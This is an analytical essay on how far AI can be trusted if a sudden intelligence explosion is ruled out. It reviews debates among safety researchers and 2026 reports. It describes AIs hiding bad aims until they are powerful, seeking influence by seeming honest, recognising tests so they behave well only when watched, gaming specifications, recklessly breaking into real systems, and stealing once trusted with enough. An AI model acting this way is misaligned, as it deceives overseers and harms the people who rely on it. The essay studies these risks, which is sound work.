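Lowering the chance of a FOOM from 100 per cent to 1 per cent reduces the evidence needed to trust a well-behaved AI by only two-thirds. If half of badly disposed AIs are patient enough to keep behaving well, the chance that a well-behaved AI has bad aims never falls below 33 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance of a FOOM, no record of good behaviour would then be long enough to justify trust. This is AI paranoia, and in this example ordinary cost-benefit reasoning justifies it unless the chance of a FOOM is below 0.2 per cent.

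An obvious objection is that this reasoning could justify distrust of anything. Goertzel imagines aliens watching us and waiting for someone to reach an IQ of 333, when they will swoop down and eat us. Nobody can disprove this or estimate its probability, and he asks whether it is more outlandish than the Scary Idea. Barnett and colleagues use the example of a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. Many motives could explain the cookies, from generosity to a plot to poison everyone, but sensible people don't refuse them.

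The cookie example leaves out most of the argument. People know a lot about co-workers, including that hardly any are poisoners. If one in ten million is, and poisoners bring cookies as often as anyone else, then a co-worker who brings cookies still has a one in ten million chance of being a poisoner. Police could also still arrest a poisoner, whereas an AI might become impossible to stop after FOOM. But Barnett and colleagues are right that listing possible bad motives doesn't make any of them probable. They would add that AIs already have a good record from millions of daily conversations. Their opponents would answer that the AI had no chance of winning against humans during any of those conversations.

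The aliens are harder to dismiss, because they too would leave no second try, so the difference between them and FOOM has to come from probability. Yudkowsky accepted this in his exchange with Caplan, agreeing that "possibility" means nothing and only probabilities matter. Michael Nielsen, a quantum computing expert, argues in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* that once human-level AI exists, a reasonable estimate of the chance that it can bootstrap itself to much greater intelligence is between 10 and 90 per cent. He thinks a figure much below 10 per cent would require some deep insight into why bootstrapping is impossible. According to MIRI, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion by 2100 at between 0.2 and about 70 per cent after allowing for the other steps.

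But ignorance alone can't justify the 10 per cent, since nobody has a deep insight into why there are no waiting aliens either. FOOM deserves a higher probability than the aliens because there is evidence about how it would happen. AI already does some AI research, and estimates of the returns to that research fall on both sides of the level at which AI improving AI would become self-sustaining.

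In a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the philosopher Will MacAskill says his best guess is that full automation of AI research would bring three to five years of progress in one year. He gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance to much larger software explosions, which he says he takes very seriously. That is far above the 0.2 per cent in the example, although a large software explosion wouldn't necessarily leave one AI in control. MacAskill favours many partial measures, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion, and doesn't conclude that development must stop. Slowing an explosion would also give people more opportunities to test an AI.

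Refusing to trust an AI can also do extreme harm. Goertzel argues that advanced AI could cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous technologies, and that people would die if we avoided it because of speculative fears. Anyone who makes the small-probability argument has to count these deaths too. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a FOOM and a 50 per cent chance that the AI has bad aims, using it adds half a percentage point to the risk of extinction. If the AI also reduced the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic by half a point, the total risk would stay the same.

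## What distrust would remain if FOOM were ruled out

If someone proved that FOOM was impossible, the half percentage point of extinction risk in that example would disappear. But an AI with bad aims might do irreversible harm over several years, so people would still have to decide how much to trust AI.

Progress without a FOOM could also be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In the forecast the essay describes, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. It becomes significantly superhuman within another year. A government that needs two years to pass a law could respond only twice in that time.

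The table shows how each premise for distrust fares if progress takes years, and if many AIs of similar ability share the lead.

| Premise | Progress takes years | Many AIs share the lead |
|---|---|---|
| A weak AI with bad aims has a reason to behave well | Stands, though a long wait is riskier for the AI | Stands |
| An AI becomes unbeatable before people can respond | Falls | Falls for any single AI |
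| Aims that look good at one level of ability may turn out badly at the next | Weakens | Stands |
| People get no second try | Weakens | Weakens, unless the AIs fail or act together |

### Why some people would relax

Caplan, who sided with Hanson on speed, thought that if AIs turned out dangerously "un-nice", it would be because governments had built them that way on purpose. This scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist. A greater role for AI in nuclear politics made him a little less worried, because human error and passion had mattered so much there.

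A reader objected that Caplan had agreed that an AI with almost any aim would seek resources and hide its real thoughts, which suggests that a company could build a dangerous one by accident. Caplan could answer that, without FOOM, such an AI would still face armies, police and other AIs of similar strength, as a hostile government does. Another reader imagined an Interpol of AIs that would catch the dangerous ones. Someone replied that humans have no Interpol to protect squirrels, so AIs that keep order among themselves won't necessarily protect people.

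Barnett and colleagues expect people to fix problems as AI gradually improves. They compare this gradual improvement to genetically engineering people for higher intelligence. After many generations, the enhanced people could easily defeat everyone else, but the project would never have to be safe on the first try, because earlier generations would have revealed problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare slow progress to raising dragons in order to enslave them. They say that however slowly the dragons grow, once they are mature they will "all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing up slowly would make them safer. Slow growth would help a lot if the keepers could tell a resentful young dragon from a contented one, but very little if every young dragon was friendly until it could breathe fire. So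 the dispute comes back to whether an AI could hide its intentions, which gradual progress makes riskier for the AI but doesn't rule out.

In November 2025, El Louadi went further than either in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that nobody had observed any step from self-improvement to catastrophe. He wrote that the fear of superintelligence distracts people from harms they can already see, such as lost jobs and a few companies' control of most computing power. Part of his case has become outdated over the past year, since AI now seems to be speeding up AI research and models have broken into real computer systems. His worry about concentrated power has held up better, and it doesn't depend on FOOM.

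### Does the case for doom need a sudden jump?

In September 2025, two people who both worry about superintelligence disagreed in public about how much of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would hold without a sudden jump in AI ability. Clara Collier argued in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, that the book's certainty of extinction depends on such a jump. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Collier thought this made failure certain only if a superintelligence would be so different from today's AIs that studying them would teach us nothing about it. She thought people would get more than one try if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast. She added that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but that it has spent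 plenty of time there.

Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that FOOM isn't essential to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most of the book's main claims, such as that nobody knows how to give an AI good values or that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to want power, don't depend on how fast AI improves. In the book's takeover story, the AI can't improve itself much until it has already won. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that their argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

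Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. People already have relevant experience with spacecraft, but they would get only one chance to deflect the asteroid, because missing would kill everyone. He agreed that slow progress is better and that failures with weaker AIs would teach people something, but he saw those failures as practice at an easier task.

Collier replied in the comments that "FOOM" had been the wrong word, but that the story still needs "a pretty radical discontinuity". In the story, an AI thinks for sixteen hours overnight and by morning has a plan to escape that no earlier AI could have carried out. She also doubted that any particular level of intelligence guarantees victory. AIs might outperform human experts for a long time without being able to take over the world, and the outcome would depend on how people responded. Biologists had told her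 that the bioengineering in such stories would need many slow experiments. Another commenter defended the story by arguing that earlier versions of the AI probably also wanted to escape but weren't capable enough to do it.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a try. Harms counts only the first AI that could take over the world, and people can't, by definition, fail with that one twice. Collier also counts earlier attempts that teach people something about that AI. Suppose the first AI able to take over would have a 50 per cent chance of bad aims if its makers had learned nothing from earlier ones. If each of five earlier failures lets them cut that chance by a third, it falls to about 7 per cent. People still get only one try at an AI that could take over, but with much better odds. But if the lessons don't apply to more capable AIs, the chance stays at 50 per cent even if progress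 takes decades.

Harms is right that the danger doesn't require a sudden jump. Collier is also right that near-certain doom requires either a jump or some other reason why the lessons won't carry over. Harms's point matters more to someone deciding whether to trust an AI, because an AI that could take over the world would be alarming even if it had only a 7 per cent chance of having bad aims.

### Small steps can still go wrong

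Gradual progress weakens the premise that an AI's aims may turn out badly at the next level of ability. It entirely removes one version of this worry, that an AI's values would change beyond recognition as it rewrote itself during a FOOM. Collier says this was once Yudkowsky's main reason to expect alien values, though Harms doesn't remember it that way.

A smaller change in ability is also less likely to produce a sudden catastrophe. But *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that each small change still carries some risk, and gradual progress involves many more of them. Suppose one large jump has a 40 per cent chance of producing a dangerous surprise, and each of 50 small steps has a 1 per cent chance. The chance of at least one surprise is about 40 per cent either way.

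Small steps help because people may be able to correct a small surprise. If they catch and fix nine out of ten surprises, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 5 per cent. If the AI hides the surprises, or people ignore them because the product is selling well, the chance stays near 40 per cent.

### Losing control slowly

Christiano expected a gradual takeoff and still thought it could end badly. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he describes two ways this could happen.

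In one scenario, nobody builds a hostile AI. Trial and error makes AI very good at achieving goals that people can measure, and these goals slowly diverge from what people want. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security might at first do so by preventing crime, but later find that hiding its failures works better. Investors might believe their money was improving the world because AI advisers told them convincing stories. People would fix many such problems, but eventually the system would be too complicated for them to understand, and they would need more AI to repair it. Christiano thinks people might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

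In the other scenario, some AIs want influence. Developers keep whatever performs well in training, and an AI that wants influence has a reason to perform well, because developers will then use it. If people give more responsibility to AIs that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Such an AI doesn't need a FOOM, because it can earn money for its owners and give sensible advice, and it becomes harder to remove as more people depend on it. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce AIs like this, but he saw some hope because training changes an AI gradually, so it might be doing roughly what people want before it is clever enough to benefit from pretending.

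A crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack could then end the second story suddenly. If many automated systems failed at once and people could no longer manage without them, influence-seeking AIs would have little reason to keep cooperating. Fixing small failures well in the years before might have made matters worse in one respect, because people might never see a medium-sized failure that frightened them into stronger action.

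Both stories undermine the hope that, without a singleton, people would always get a second try. On AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, Christiano compared the situation to delegating the world's work to 100 billion employees. After a while nobody could reverse the decision, because AIs would be doing nearly all the work and wouldn't want it reversed. This could happen even if many companies owned the AIs and no single AI was stronger than the rest.

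In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), the computer scientist Viktoriya Krakovna wrote that she would consider general AI a threat to humanity's existence even if she knew an explosion was impossible. One of her reasons is that AI may do what people ask for instead of what they want. In an experiment she cites, an evolutionary program that was supposed to design a circuit to produce a regular oscillating signal instead built a makeshift radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers. She also expected AI to be hard to contain, and thought many researchers would be tempted to skip inconvenient precautions.

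Krakovna doubted that slow progress would keep people in control. Governments and universities respond slowly, and might not keep up with an AI that took months or even years to reach or pass human level. Companies and countries would also have strong incentives to keep making AI more powerful, and these might be stronger without FOOM, since each gradual improvement would bring in money without an obvious disaster.

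Cannell, whose case against FOOM rests on the efficiency of the brain, also expects some AIs to seek power. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he predicts they would do so covertly and wouldn't want to kill everyone, because people would remain useful to the economy as efficient general-purpose robots. He thinks that if AI does cause human extinction, it will probably do so by slowly outcompeting people economically. He tells his readers that they will probably die when they can no longer afford the technology that keeps them alive.

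This could happen even if every AI were honest. The electricity for a brain-sized AI might cost ten cents an hour, by Cannell's earlier figures. If such an AI could do an accountant's job and other costs were small, few clients would pay a human accountant more than a few dollars a day. People who owned shares or received a public income might live very well. But that would depend on who owned the AIs and who made the laws, which nobody can learn by examining an AI's aims.

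By 2026 Christiano no longer counted on years of warning. That September he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that there was a meaningful risk of rapid acceleration leading to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He thought the full automation of AI research could easily be anywhere from several months to several years away. Two months later, in *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reported Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. These forecasts concern a fast takeoff, so ruling out FOOM would remove some of the risk he now sees, but his slower scenarios from 2019 would remain.

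### What current models show

Several findings from 2026 bear on how far to trust AI, and none of them assumes that FOOM is possible.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which don't include another that UK government testers reported.

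These incidents are poor evidence for a treacherous turn, since a treacherous AI would have tried to hide what it was doing. They are better evidence for Krakovna's worries about containment and unintended results. The models damaged people's security while working on their assigned tasks, and an ordinary mistake by their developers was enough to allow it.

The companies' response also gives some support to Barnett and colleagues. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that after a wave of such incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. They had time to discover a problem and react, which they might not have in a FOOM. But Cotra also warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made models better behaved or has only taught them to do well on behaviour tests.

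Models that recognise tests make this harder still. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Its testers therefore rarely saw how it behaves when it isn't considering that possibility. This doesn't show that the model was deceiving anyone, since an honest model might also notice that a scenario looked artificial.

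Suppose a friendly AI never slips in a test, while a badly disposed AI has a 10 per cent chance of slipping in each test that it doesn't suspect is a test, and never slips in the others. If it suspects none of 100 tests, it has almost no chance of passing them all, so a clean record would be excellent evidence of good aims. If it suspects 96 of them, it can slip only in the other four, and it has a 66 per cent chance of passing those. A clean record would then raise the chance that an AI is friendly from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent.

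A model can also be wrong to suspect that it is being tested. In the four incidents, models treated real systems as part of a simulation. An AI that often believes it is in a test might behave well because it expects someone to be watching, or carelessly because it thinks nothing it does is real.

Companies judge new models partly by the record of earlier ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites the company's experience with its previous models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. This argument is stronger if progress is gradual, since each model then resembles the one before it. But Anthropic acknowledges as limitations that models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

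In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but did neither.

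People can reasonably feel safe with an AI that is too weak to do much harm, but its weakness gives them no reason to trust its aims. They also lose this reassurance as AI improves, whether that takes three weeks or five years. Slow progress gives researchers more time to find something better than weakness to rely on.

### Learning from mistakes and judging a particular AI

Ruling out FOOM would give people more chances to learn from mistakes, but it would not be evidence that any particular AI was friendly. Someone who thinks an AI assistant is 64 per cent likely to have good aims should still think so after learning that FOOM is impossible, because that discovery is about how fast AI can improve, not about the assistant's aims.

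Ruling out FOOM should change how much evidence people demand before trusting an AI. The earlier calculation, with a benefit of 1 and a loss of 1,000, applies to any irreversible loss, however slowly it happens. Suppose an AI with bad aims has a 2 per cent chance of causing such a loss, 1 per cent through a FOOM and 1 per cent through a slow loss of control. The AI is worth using only if its chance of having bad aims is below about 5 per cent. Ruling out FOOM raises that limit to about 9 per cent. If FOOM had been the only way to suffer an irreversible loss, ruling it out would make the AI worth using at almost any chance of bad aims, because people could always correct it.

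How much distrust would remain therefore depends on how large the risk from slower AI progress is, and people who agree about FOOM can still disagree about that. Caplan and Barnett think the risk is small, so for them ruling out FOOM would remove most of the reason for distrust, while Christiano and Krakovna think it is large enough that much of the reason would remain.

More chances to correct mistakes help only if people notice the mistakes. Suppose a developer's first model has a 20 per cent chance of having bad aims, and the developer can halve the chance for the next model each time it discovers a problem. After four discoveries, the chance is just over 1 per cent. But if models with bad aims hide them well enough, the developer discovers nothing, and its tenth model has the same 20 per cent chance as its first. In either case, the developer's safety record might look excellent to outsiders.

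Better grounds for trust would have to come from evidence about an AI's aims. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to get roughly the aims they train for, because training adjusts every connection in an AI's network directly, whereas evolution could shape human motives only through genes. They compare training to raising a child in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral. The child will very probably grow up to agree. Cannell adds that language models learn from human writing and so partly copy human minds, though he says this doesn't make them safe by default.

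If these arguments are right, they support trusting AI whether or not FOOM is possible. But a reader of Barnett and colleagues objected that a superintelligent person could also be a disaster, because people are often selfish. An AI with human motives might likewise use its power for itself. The comparison with a child also assumes that an AI absorbs the values it is taught, but it might learn only which answers its teachers reward.

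People could also limit what an AI is able to do, whatever its aims. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, points out that an AI doesn't need to be very intelligent to cause a disaster if someone gives it access to a dangerous system and the knowledge to use it. Luuk simulated AIs that make progress by choosing ideas and testing them. One picked the best available idea 90 per cent of the time and otherwise chose at random, while a weaker one picked it 10 per cent of the time. The stronger AI finished 8.6 times sooner in a purely digital setting, but only 2.8 times sooner when some steps needed slow authorisation, because the approvals took equally long for both. But neither AI in the simulation could persuade an official to approve something quickly or find a way round the check.

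Without FOOM, people could extend such access in stages. A company might let an AI make payments of up to $1,000, check its conduct for three months, and then raise the limit to $10,000. The company would probably catch a dishonest AI early if it was careless, but a patient one would pass every stage and steal only when the limit was high enough. The company could survive the theft if it never let the AI control more money than the company could afford to lose. That limit would be hard to keep if competitors who trusted their AIs with everything were making more money.
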